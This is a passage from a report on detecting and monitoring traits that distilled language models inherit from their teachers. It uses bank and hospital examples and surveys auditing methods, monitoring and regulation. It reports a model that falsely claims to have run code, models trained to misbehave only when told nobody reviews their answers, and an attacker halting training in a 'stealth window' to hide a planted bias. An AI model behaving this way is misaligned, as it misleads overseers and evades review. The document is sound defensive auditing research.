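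Suppose a bank's student model has a bias that raises its score for "Northgate" by 2 when a customer asks about holidays, but other changes lower the score by 1.8. The net rise of 0.2 would rarely show. If the prefix copies all of the bias but only a quarter of the other changes, the rise becomes 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, nearly eight times as large. A prefix big enough to copy everything would return the rise to 0.2, and one that was too small would miss part of the bias. The method should therefore work best at an intermediate size, and in tests with prefixes of 4 to 64 tokens, it worked best at 16.

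Talaei and colleagues made suspect models by distilling Llama 3.2 3B on number sequences. The teacher's system prompt told it to always name owls as its favourite animal, or Fanta as its favourite soda. During training, they tracked how often the student named the target animal or soda when asked about that subject (the preference rate) and how often it did so in answers to unrelated questions (the leakage rate). The preference rate rose first, and they took the suspect models from the stealth window, the stage of training when the preference rate is already high but the leakage rate has not yet risen. An attacker could deliberately stop training at this stage, or a vendor could do so by accident when cutting training short to save money.

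Two investigator agents, Petri and the AuditBench agent, each questioned every model in 30 separate sessions. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent identified the preference.

| Model questioned | Owl: Petri | Owl: AuditBench agent | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37 | 13 | 33 | 17 |
| Base model with prefix | 70 | 30 | 100 | 67 |
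| Base model with LoRA adapter | 10 | 6 | 47 | 20 |
| Full copy of the suspect | 17 | 11 | 47 | 40 |

The LoRA and full copies had also learned the preference. The full copy named Fanta in 74% of its answers to questions about soda. But both copies had enough capacity to also learn the suspect model's tendency not to mention Fanta when asked about other subjects.

But limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers reduced the LoRA adapter to rank 1, Petri identified Fanta in only 37% of sessions, and the rate did not exceed 47% at any rank up to 256. They suggest that the prefix is also better suited to recovering a bias that came from a system prompt, as the teacher's did. A prompt influences a model through the same internal states that the prefix supplies, so the prefix can come close to reconstructing the prompt.

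This makes the results harder to apply to students of teachers such as R1, whose traits did not come from a prompt. Talaei and colleagues did not test any such students, and they expect the method to work less well when a bias has entered the model in a less concentrated form.

The evidence for the theory is also incomplete. The eight strongest patterns in the owl model's shift contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total change, which confirms that the bias is concentrated. But for these patterns to amplify the bias, they would have to contain more than 100% of the owl signal, which would mean that the discarded changes had been masking it.

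The method did work in several other tests. Petri identified both preferences in every session when the teacher's prompt described the owl or the drink without naming it. It still found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions after further training on maths problems. Results were weaker with Qwen3-4B, where the prefix raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

False alarms are a bigger concern. Petri's instructions stated that the model had a planted preference, and in about a quarter of sessions the agent reported an enthusiasm for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. Talaei and colleagues report no test on an unbiased model, so the false alarm rate for an unbiased student is unknown. A bank should put a control student through the same procedure and take a finding seriously only if it recurs across many sessions.

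### Reading a single adapter

If a vendor trained the student with LoRA, the adapter contains everything that training changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a "weight lens" that converts an adapter into a ranked list of words. For each candidate word w, the researchers use the base model to find a direction t, of length 1, that represents the word in the model's internal state. They then calculate

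score(w) = Σ |tᵀΔW|²,

where ΔW is the adapter's change to one weight matrix and the sum runs over the matrices that write to the internal state. A word gets a high score if the adapter tends to push the internal state along that word's direction, towards it or away from it. The calculation does not involve running the student at all.

The researchers tested 30 students of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on number lists from teachers that favoured one of three animals or three colours. For 24 students, the teacher's favourite ranked first among 12,688 words. For the other six, closely related words ranked first, with "kitten" for five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student.

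Examining the weights identified inherited traits much more accurately than examining the students' answers. With 30 animals or colours to choose from, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by how much each one's probability as an answer had risen from the base model put the right one first for only 5. With a threshold that caught 90% of the students with a trait, the lens also flagged none of the ten neutral students.

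The method was poor at detecting dislikes. For 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, the highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing never reached the top ten. A modified version, which removed each top word in turn and ranked the rest again, found the hated thing for about half of these students. A bank might therefore find that its student favours Northgate but miss that it disparages a competitor. Some biases, such as taking one group's pain less seriously, may not correspond to any single word or phrase.

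These students had learned little except a preference and how to continue number lists. An adapter trained for banking would also contain a lot of information about banking, which could push a faint preference far down the ranking.

### Finding what several adapters have in common

STIFLE, the method proposed in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, is meant to separate a trait from the skills learned alongside it. It assumes that a teacher passes on its trait about equally across tasks, while different tasks require different skills.

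The distiller has one teacher write m datasets, each for a different task, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Write Δⱼ for the change in weights that dataset j produces, treated as one long vector, and Δ̄ for the mean of these vectors. The scatter matrix

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

records how much the changes vary from one dataset to another in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

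û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the datasets differ, relative to those in which they are similar. Dividing the result by its length gives a vector of length 1.

In an invented example with only two dimensions, one measures the trait and the other a skill.

| Dataset | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Customer letters | 0.9 | 2 |
| News summaries | 1.1 | 2 |
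| Loan calculations | 0.9 | 6 |
| Computer code | 1.1 | 6 |

The mean Δ̄ is (1, 4), which points mostly towards the skill. The trait and skill components are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.01 and 4, so S = diag(0.01, 4) and S⁻¹ = diag(100, 0.25). Multiplying gives S⁻¹Δ̄ = (100, 1). After normalising, û is about (1.00, 0.01), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

The researchers prove that this works under three assumptions:

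- The trait appears in every update with the same sign, and it varies less, relative to its average size, than any skill the tasks share.
- The strength of the trait is unrelated to how much each dataset uses those skills.
- Changes peculiar to one task cancel out in the average, and the updates vary enough for the calculation to be possible.

Relative variation is the variance divided by the square of the mean. In the example, it is 0.01 for the trait and 4/16 = 0.25 for the skill. Apart from small error terms, the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most (0.01/0.25)², or 0.16%. If the trait had transferred erratically, with values of 0, 2, 0 and 2, the first assumption would fail, and S⁻¹Δ̄ would be (1, 1), an equal mixture of trait and skill.

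A real update has far more dimensions, about 20 million in the published tests, and the full matrix S would have about 400 trillion entries. But nine updates can vary around their mean in at most eight directions, so the calculation needs only a 9 × 9 matrix and takes less compute than training the adapters.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, rank-8 LoRA adapters and teachers with a favourite animal. Six of the ten tasks involved continuing lists of numbers, names, colours, instruments, minerals or chemical elements. The other four were writing code, reasoning about maths, reasoning about common sense and summarising news. For each animal, the researchers estimated the trait's direction from nine adapters and removed it from the tenth. On the tasks where they measured performance, removing the direction at the right strength eliminated the learned preference without harming performance. But finding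 that strength requires a test for the trait, so the tester has to identify the trait first.

To identify it, the researchers exaggerated the change. They replaced a new adapter's update Δ with

Δ − α(Δ · û)û,

where α = 1 removes the estimated direction completely and larger values push the model the opposite way. At values between roughly 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Beyond that it produced gibberish. The model also named the animal when asked which animals it disliked, so this step reveals the subject of a trait but is poor evidence of whether the student is for or against it.

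STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher had no unusual trait. It is untested on traits that appear only in response to a trigger. The same system prompt gave the teacher its preference in every task, which fits the assumption that the trait transfers evenly.

The researchers argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less dangerous because student models will not acquire it reliably. Hospitals still have reason for concern, since the student model in Dubiński and colleagues' study did inherit a habit that depended on a name in the prompt.

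### Testing how easily a student learns a behaviour

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) base a test on this idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They write a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tune the model on them, allowing only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights to change. Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in new answers. They then divide this score by the score reached when all the trainable weights can change, to adjust for some behaviours being harder to learn than others.

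For example, suppose a student scores 60 when only 5% of its weights can change during training and 80 when all of them can, a ratio of 0.75. If its base model scores 16 and 80, a ratio of 0.2, the student probably had the behaviour already. The test can't distinguish the two models if so few weights can change that neither learns anything, or so many that both learn easily.

Unlike the others in this section, this method requires the tester to suspect a behaviour, but the tester doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. One of them left out obvious risks, which would be dangerous in a medical assistant. Ten common ways of provoking a model, such as writing the start of its answer, did not distinguish these models from matching controls, but fine-tuning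 5% of the weights distinguished all five from the controls.

They then dropped the controls and trained every model on all five behaviours. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour at nearly full strength and the other behaviours much more weakly. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was leaving long tasks unfinished, which none of the models learned easily.

The examples do not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B using 200 examples of a related behaviour for each. For one model that opposed particular AI laws, they used examples that dismissed safety checks at AI companies. The result may overstate how well the method works, because they chose models that showed their behaviour clearly.

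The most relevant results involve behaviour that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained it on distressed answers, changing 15–25% of the adapter's weights had about as much effect as changing all of them. This was not true of two similar models without the tendency. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the adapter's weights, its ratio for this behaviour was 0.64, compared with zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. A bank could use the same approach to check whether its student model invents transactions or calculations.

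Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The best fraction of weights varied between behaviours, so a tester would have to try several. The tester would also have to compare the student with its base model on both the suspected behaviour and unrelated ones. Without these comparisons, a student that learns everything quickly could be mistaken for one with a hidden behaviour.

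### Putting the trait into words

The methods that compare models or weights mostly produce single words or a model that testers still have to question. Text optimisation, as in the SALVE method described earlier, produces a readable system prompt.

Hu and colleagues show that a search for prompts has to take readability into account, because a prompt can help a model predict a teacher's outputs without revealing the teacher's trait. They measured how well a model predicted number lists from teachers with a favourite animal when given different prompts, using the average loss per token, where lower is better. The loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's real one. SALVE's prompts averaged 0.437 and usually named the animal. Another method reached 0.452, but its prompts were meaningless strings that never named the animal.

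A trait that SALVE finds in the data can emerge even if the first student did not pick it up. Students based on two Llama 3 models barely changed after the usual training on number lists, but adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during training and testing made the trait appear. Training only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors had the same effect. If a vendor tests one student and does not find the trait, the dataset may still be unsafe to reuse, because a different training method could bring the trait out.

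Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on preference data, usually with one model selecting the data and a different model learning from it. A small OLMo model chose 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs of answers to encourage flattery or misalignment, and SALVE was run three times with each of five student models. For nearly every student, at least one run produced a prompt from which an auditor model could usually identify the trait. The auditor could almost never do this with prompts from randomly chosen pairs.

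However, the wording of a recovered prompt can include invented details. One prompt recovered from the flattery data contained advice against saying anything negative about people, followed by a warning that its author was "very judgmental about carbs". A tester should repeat the search and ignore details that appear only once.

A single prompt may describe only the most obvious effect of a dataset. For a bank's training data, that prompt might be an instruction to act as a helpful banking assistant. Hu and colleagues recovered traits from mixtures of trait-carrying and unrelated data, but a faint preference among thousands of ordinary banking answers would be harder to recover.

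### What a deployer can run alone

Only some of these methods are open to an institution that did not train its model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main computing effort | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Complete output scores from the student and base model, which must divide text into the same tokens | One pass over about 30,000 positions of text, with no training | A deployer with both models |
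| Distill to Detect | The base model's weights and the student's output probabilities | Training a small prefix at several sizes, then auditing each result | A deployer with both models |
| Weight lens | The student's adapter and the base model | Very little | A deployer with both |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The student's weights, examples of the suspected behaviour, and a model or behaviour for comparison | Many short training runs | A deployer with the student's weights |
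| STIFLE | The base model and several datasets from the same teacher | One fine-tuning run for each dataset | The distiller, or anyone who can get enough data from the teacher |
| SALVE | The training data and the weights of a suitable model | Optimising one artificial prompt, then scoring up to 768 candidate texts | The distiller, or a deployer that has the data |

A bank that can only query an assistant on its vendor's servers would normally have to ask the vendor to run these tests. Even the vendor may be unable to run STIFLE if it bought the student model from another company or can no longer query the teacher.

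Testing smaller models takes modest computing time. Each of Kane and colleagues' runs on 8-billion-parameter models took 14 to 89 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, but the full set of tests took 291 hours because they repeated the training for many behaviours, fractions and controls. A hospital could reduce this time by first using Diff Mining to look for suspicious topics, then fine-tuning only on behaviours related to them.

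Hospitals running a distilled R1 have the necessary models, but their student differs from its base model in much more than one preference, because distillation also taught it to write long chains of reasoning. A small prefix that captures the most consistent difference would probably capture that style, and Diff Mining might return words common in reasoning. No published test compares the student with a control student instead of the base model, but this should help because both students would have learned to reason, and the main remaining differences would come from their teachers.

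The evidence for most of these methods comes from small models and harmless preferences. Distill to Detect has worked on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters with a preference for owls or Fanta. The STIFLE and weight-lens results come from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all concern animals or colours. Diff Mining was tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, and limited-parameter fine-tuning on models of up to 35 billion parameters. These models are closer to the systems that hospitals use, but neither test involved a trait inherited from a teacher.

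A bank can still use these methods to identify possible inherited traits, then test for them with matched pairs. If the methods find nothing, that is only weak reassurance, because no one has measured how often they detect an inherited financial or medical bias.

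## Monitoring a distilled model in use

Most monitoring of deployed models looks for drift, a change in a model's inputs or performance since launch. An inherited trait is usually present from the first day, so drift monitoring can miss it. Suppose a bank's student model recommends Northgate's funds in 23% of investment conversations both at launch and a year later. A drift monitor would raise no alarm, even if a model without the trait would have recommended them in only 20%.

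Hospitals often compare a tool's performance with its original results. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a physician at a large academic health system described putting a tool into use, then checking whether its overall performance still matched the published figures. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, trace this habit to older medical models. Developers trained each of those models for one task on one population, so its performance got worse as patients changed. Developers don't train language models for a particular hospital's patients, so there is less reason to expect their performance to decline steadily after launch.

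Kellogg and colleagues propose pooling errors from tasks that use the same ability, such as summarising. This could expose a trait that rarely appears in any one task. But if the pooled error rate has been constant since launch, the hospital still needs something else to compare it with.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that an intensive care unit in Bern found in BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The model's risk scores fell when laboratory results went out of date. Among patients whose condition worsened within eight hours, the average score fell from 0.18 when the last result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. BEACON had apparently learned to treat recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. Earlier tests had found only a minor effect because they excluded periods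 with missing measurements. BEACON is not a distilled language model, but the case shows how a hospital can find a fault that was present from the start by comparing a model's scores with what happens to patients, rather than with its scores at launch.

### A reference outside the student

For many traits, no later event can be used to check the model's answers. For example, nobody finds out which fund a customer should have been offered. The alternative is to have another model answer a sample of the same live cases and compare the answers. The other model should ideally be a control student or, if none is available, the base model.

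Each week, the bank would draw a random sample of conversations and give the reference model the exact same inputs, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Customers would never see the reference model's answers. A judge would score both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the bank would track the difference. If a newspaper article makes more customers ask about Northgate, both models receive those questions, so the difference should change much less than the student's rate.

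A control student is usually a better reference than the base model because it has been trained for the same job. The base model may answer in the wrong format or fail at the task, which makes differences hard to interpret. Comparing against either one will not reveal a trait that the base model already had, so people still need to judge some answers on their merits.

Long conversations are harder to replay through the reference model because a customer's later messages respond to the student's earlier answers, which may already have slanted the conversation. The comparison is therefore cleanest for first answers. If the student is an agent, the bank would have to simulate its tools during the replay so that the reference model could not make a second payment.

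The same pairs of answers can help reveal traits nobody has thought of. Every month, a third model could describe how the two models' answers differ, as in Kempf and colleagues' method.

### What to record

None of this works without records of what the student received and wrote. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log for medical AI, called MedLog, with nine fields for each use of a model:

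- a header with the time and an identifier
- the model and its version
- the user or program that called it
- the patient or claim concerned
- the inputs
- intermediate steps, such as retrieved documents
- the outputs
- later outcomes
- users' feedback

For a distilled student, the model field should also identify the base model, teacher, distillation run, adapter and level of compression, as far as the deployer knows them. The log also has to show which model produced each answer. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's ChatEHR, a system for questioning patient records that chooses a language model partly by input length. In such a system, a trait of the model that handles long inputs could be mistaken for a problem with long records.

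Privacy limits how much an institution can keep. MedLog can store references to clinical data instead of the data itself, keep full details for only a sample of cases, and delete detailed records sooner than summaries. Some of that sample should be random, because if the system saves full details only for cases that trigger a risk rule, the hospital cannot later look for a trait the rule was not designed to detect. Replaying a case requires the original input, so a reference to a record that staff have since edited is not enough.

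Records also let an institution find the people a fault affected. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records. Every saved prompt has an identifier, and Duke logs each use with its response, citations and feedback (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). When a fault emerges, Duke can identify the users who may have seen it.

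### Expert review of a sample

Reviewers miss things, which changes how many answers they need to read. If a trait appears in a share p of answers and a reviewer notices it with probability s, the chance of at least one catch in n answers is

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ,

and a 95% chance takes about 3/(ps) answers. Suppose the trait appears in 1 answer in 500. A perfect reviewer would need to read about 1,500 answers, while one who notices 60% of cases would need 2,500. At five minutes each, that is more than 200 hours of work.

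False alarms make the fault harder to detect. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, those 2,500 answers will produce about 25 false flags and 3 correct ones. A second reviewer may be able to tell them apart if the fault is obvious once pointed out. With a slight slant, that may be impossible, because each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. Comparing the results with a control student's answers would not solve this, since the difference between 28 flags and 25 is well within chance.

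The value of s depends heavily on the reviewer. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task at Duke found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added up the doses wrongly. According to Yeh and colleagues, the results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke fixed the fault before the task went into clinical use.

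Screening by a language model can make better use of reviewers' time. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that a judge model read the output first and people review what it flags. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 answers a month, catches 80% of the 200 that show the trait and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would then review about 1,160 answers, including 160 that show the trait. At the same 60% rate, they would recognise 96 of those 160, compared with 3 from a random sample of 2,500 answers.

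The calculation does not hold if the judge cannot detect the trait. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that judges may inherit demographic, linguistic and socioeconomic biases from their underlying models. A judge that shares the student's bias might catch none of the 200, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers it cleared.

### Test prompts, outcome gaps and complaints

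Rerunning a fixed set of test prompts every week or month shows whether the model itself has changed. The deployer can use the matched pairs written before launch, and should store the original answers from both the student and the reference model. These checks matter most for a model on a vendor's servers, because customers may not know when the vendor has updated its weights, as Kellogg and colleagues point out. It is sensible to withhold some prompts from the vendor, which might otherwise train on them. Stable results show only that the student still behaves as it did before.

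Gaps in outcomes between groups can reveal traits that no single answer shows. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments. Noori and colleagues found that it predicted a 31.7% no-show rate for evening appointments, when the true rate was 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of nearly three million predictions, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the error.

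A gap in outcomes between groups may reflect relevant differences between them rather than bias in the student. Running the control student on the same loan applications helps separate the two explanations. Decisions can also distort the outcomes used to judge them. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In Bern, 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms were followed by a new lactate test within four hours, compared with 60% of ordinary periods, so the alarms may have been changing the data the model relied on.

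Complaints are useful but unlikely to reveal a slant, because a customer whom the student steered towards Northgate cannot know what its answer about Millbrook would have been. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often dependent on informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse-event reports, which may not detect problems promptly.

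Users' judgements can also be wrong. In a Vietnamese trial of a model that monitors tetanus, Noori and colleagues examined one patient's alerts and found that clinicians had dismissed or doubted five that came less than six hours before the patient's condition became severe.

A complaint is best used as a reason to search the records. Clinicians in Bern complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after arrival, and the unit stopped sending those to doctors. A bank that received a complaint about a Northgate recommendation could replay the conversation with another company's name in place of Northgate's, then look for comparable cases.

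### A cumulative sum chart

Weekly samples are small, so a modest gap can stay hidden in the noise for months. A cumulative sum chart adds up the evidence from successive weeks. If dₜ is the gap in week t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k),

and the chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k stops small random gaps from building up, and the total never falls below zero.

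In an invented example, a bank gives its student and a control student 200 live questions about investments each week and records how often each recommends Northgate. The two models disagree on 18% of questions, so the standard error of the weekly gap is √(0.18/200), or 3 percentage points. The bank wants to detect a gap of 3 points, so it sets k to half of that, 1.5, and h to 12. It also uses the same settings for an ordinary drift chart that compares the student's rate with its rate at launch.

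| Week | Change since launch | Drift chart | Gap from control student | Reference chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 | 10.0 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14.0 |

The reference chart passes 12 in week 8. The drift chart stays close to zero and would remain there, because the student has not changed.

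A more sensitive threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. This table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm, assuming weekly results are independent and roughly normally distributed.

| True gap | Threshold of 12 | Threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 336 | 930 |
| 1.5 points | 27 | 38 |
| 3 points | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 6 points | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A separate significance test each week, made strict enough to give false alarms as rarely as the chart, would take about 25 weeks to detect a 3-point gap, compared with 8.4 for the chart. The weekly test is slower because it ignores data from earlier weeks. But a bank that kept charts for 20 independent traits would get a false alarm about every 17 weeks with a threshold of 12, or every 47 weeks with a threshold of 15. The higher threshold delays detection of a 3-point gap by only two weeks, so it is probably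 the better choice.

Noori and colleagues used a chart of this type to track how much BEACON's accuracy differed between men and women. They measured accuracy by how well the model ranked patients who would deteriorate above those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For circulatory failure, the gap between the sexes reached 0.311 in one 18-day period, and the running total briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning threshold of 0.225. The total then fell, and the researchers attributed the spike to small numbers of patients. The more lasting problem, visible without a chart, was that the model scored 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men over the whole pilot.

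### Classifiers that read internal activations

A deployer that holds the student's weights can also monitor the student's internal state. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations that the model computes anyway as it reads text. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at each token by a learned set of weights, averages the results across tokens and flags the text if the average is above a threshold.

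Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. Their preferred probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and missed 3%. Averaging could similarly miss one biased sentence in a long hospital discharge summary.

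The preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 700 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. Kramár and colleagues passed uncertain cases to a language model. This combination made fewer errors, as they weighted them, than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. The preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

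Using a probe to look for an inherited trait would be harder. Google's probes monitor what users write, and Kramár and colleagues leave monitoring a model's own output to future work. The probes also learned from many labelled examples of a known kind of misuse. A bank could create examples of favouritism by prompting its student to favour Northgate, but the student's internal state might differ when the same favouritism comes from its training. A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it reads, so the bank would have to recheck it, and probably retrain it, for each new student.

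### Consensus of several models

An institution can also try to keep a trait out of the answers instead of looking for it there. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine several models during text generation. The models share a base model but were trained on data from different sources. At each token, a rule compares the probabilities from all the models and keeps only what they agree on.

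The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any model assigned to it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The base-relative rule compares each model with the base model. If every model raised a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest rise, and if every model lowered it, the smallest fall. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. In this invented example, only student A favours Northgate. The figures are percentages.

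| Next word | Base model | Student A | Student B | Student C | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 20 | 60 | 22 | 18 | 31 | 21 |
| Millbrook | 20 | 10 | 24 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| Any other | 60 | 30 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 58 |

The minimum rule leaves some favouritism because student A also lowered the alternatives, but the base-relative rule removes it. In Narang and colleagues' experiments, the base-relative rule similarly suppressed unwanted behaviour more strongly, while the minimum rule kept slightly more of the wanted skill.

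In one test, copies of Kimi K2.6 received the same instruction to end with a joke but different favourite animals. Each copy named its animal 34 to 41 percentage points more often than the unprompted model did. Under the base-relative rule, this excess fell to 1.5 points, and at least 95% of completed answers kept the joke.

The drawback is the extra computation, since every model has to run for every token. Narang and colleagues' main proposal avoids this by training a new student on the consensus answers. They tried it with four models that had learned to classify users' requests. Even when three of the models had also trained on harmful medical advice, the new student gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers. It also classified at least 86% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. The medical test had only 16 questions, with five answers to each.

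Consensus removes only behaviours that the models do not share. When three of the four models had trained on harmful advice, 36 of 80 medical answers were bad under a looser rule that required only three models to agree. Four datasets written by one teacher would therefore offer little protection, even if they came from different vendors. The base-relative rule also falls back on the base model, so it can reproduce any bias that model has. Most banks would find it more practical to run the consensus on a weekly sample and investigate where the student departs from it.

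### When to test again

Results from before launch apply to one student in one setting. Several kinds of change should send it back for testing.

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New teacher or new training data | The student may inherit different traits, and the old control student may no longer be a fair comparison |
| New distillation run with the same teacher | Runs can differ widely, as Dang and colleagues' three did |
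| Compression to fewer bits per weight | Small changes throughout the model can tip choices that were nearly tied |
| New system prompt | A trait can be strong under one prompt and weak under another, as in Nief and colleagues' tests |
| New tools or permissions | A habit of deleting things does little harm until the student can delete them |
| New group of users or type of work | Some traits appear only on particular topics |

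The amount of testing can depend on the change. A new teacher calls for the full set of comparisons, while a reworded system prompt might need only the fixed test prompts, with more tests if the results change. Safety fixes count as changes too. After the dosing error, Duke added an instruction not to calculate doses, first to the task, then to the saved prompt, and finally to the system prompt for every Scout user. The last addition could have affected work unrelated to medication.

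Shah and colleagues write that Stanford builds a set of cases with clinician-approved answers for each automated task and reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. Stanford also adds clinicians' later corrections to the set. Matched pairs could go into the same routine with little extra work.

### What hospitals and banks have looked for

None of the published accounts from hospitals and banks appears to describe checking a model in use for inherited traits. Stanford's account of its ChatEHR system is among the most thorough. In a 10% sample of sessions, software breaks ChatEHR's summaries into separate statements and checks each against the patient's record. Shah and colleagues estimate that summaries average 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. The check would not detect bias in what summaries omit. For example, a model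 could mention severe pain more often for men than for women even if every statement were accurate.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved prompt. A prompt for up to about five users must pass over 85% of assessments of accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients. A prompt approved for the whole health system gets continuing automated fact-checks and audits by a judge model. Two of 752 saved prompts had reached that stage by August 2026. Yeh and colleagues did not re-evaluate Scout's performance or study clinical outcomes, and they describe no comparison with another model.

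At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged 3,766 calls to a language model that helps report on the quality of sepsis care. They measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked again, and found an average agreement of 95.4%. This measure can detect unstable answers but not a consistent bias, since a model that misread one group's records the same way every time would still score 100%.

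Surveys suggest that monitoring is common but uneven. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that among US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after launch. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), adds that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models. These figures cover predictive models, so they are weak evidence about language models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

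Banks have published less. Hong Kong's banking regulator ran trials in which banks tested generative AI, and its report includes guidance on continuing monitoring (HKMA, 2025). The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* mainly reports time saved, along with favourable ratings from 86% of users. Staff could rate an assistant highly without noticing that it treats some customers' transactions as more suspicious than others'.

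Many banks rely on staff to check what a model writes, but few measure how well this works. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five surveyed banks used tools to monitor the effectiveness of human review, for example by tracking how many errors reviewers detect. The other banks have no measured value of s for the sample-size formula. They could estimate it by slipping answers with known faults into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch.

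## What financial and medical regulators ask for

No US regulator of banks or medical devices appears to require tests for inherited traits, or to make institutions identify the teacher model. Regulators published a lot about AI in 2026, but the main US documents are non-binding guidance, notes for examiners and requests for comment. A bank or device maker could follow them carefully and still miss an inherited trait. Some of the documents do encourage asking where a model came from, and a bank can put those questions to its vendor.

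### The US guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors use "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a sound one. From 2011, US banks used guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

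The new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products. Validation includes checking that a model's design is sound and comparing its outputs with what later happened. Either check could expose an inherited trait in a credit model, such as a tendency to predict far more defaults in one group of borrowers than occur. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover a distilled model that writes text for customers or staff.

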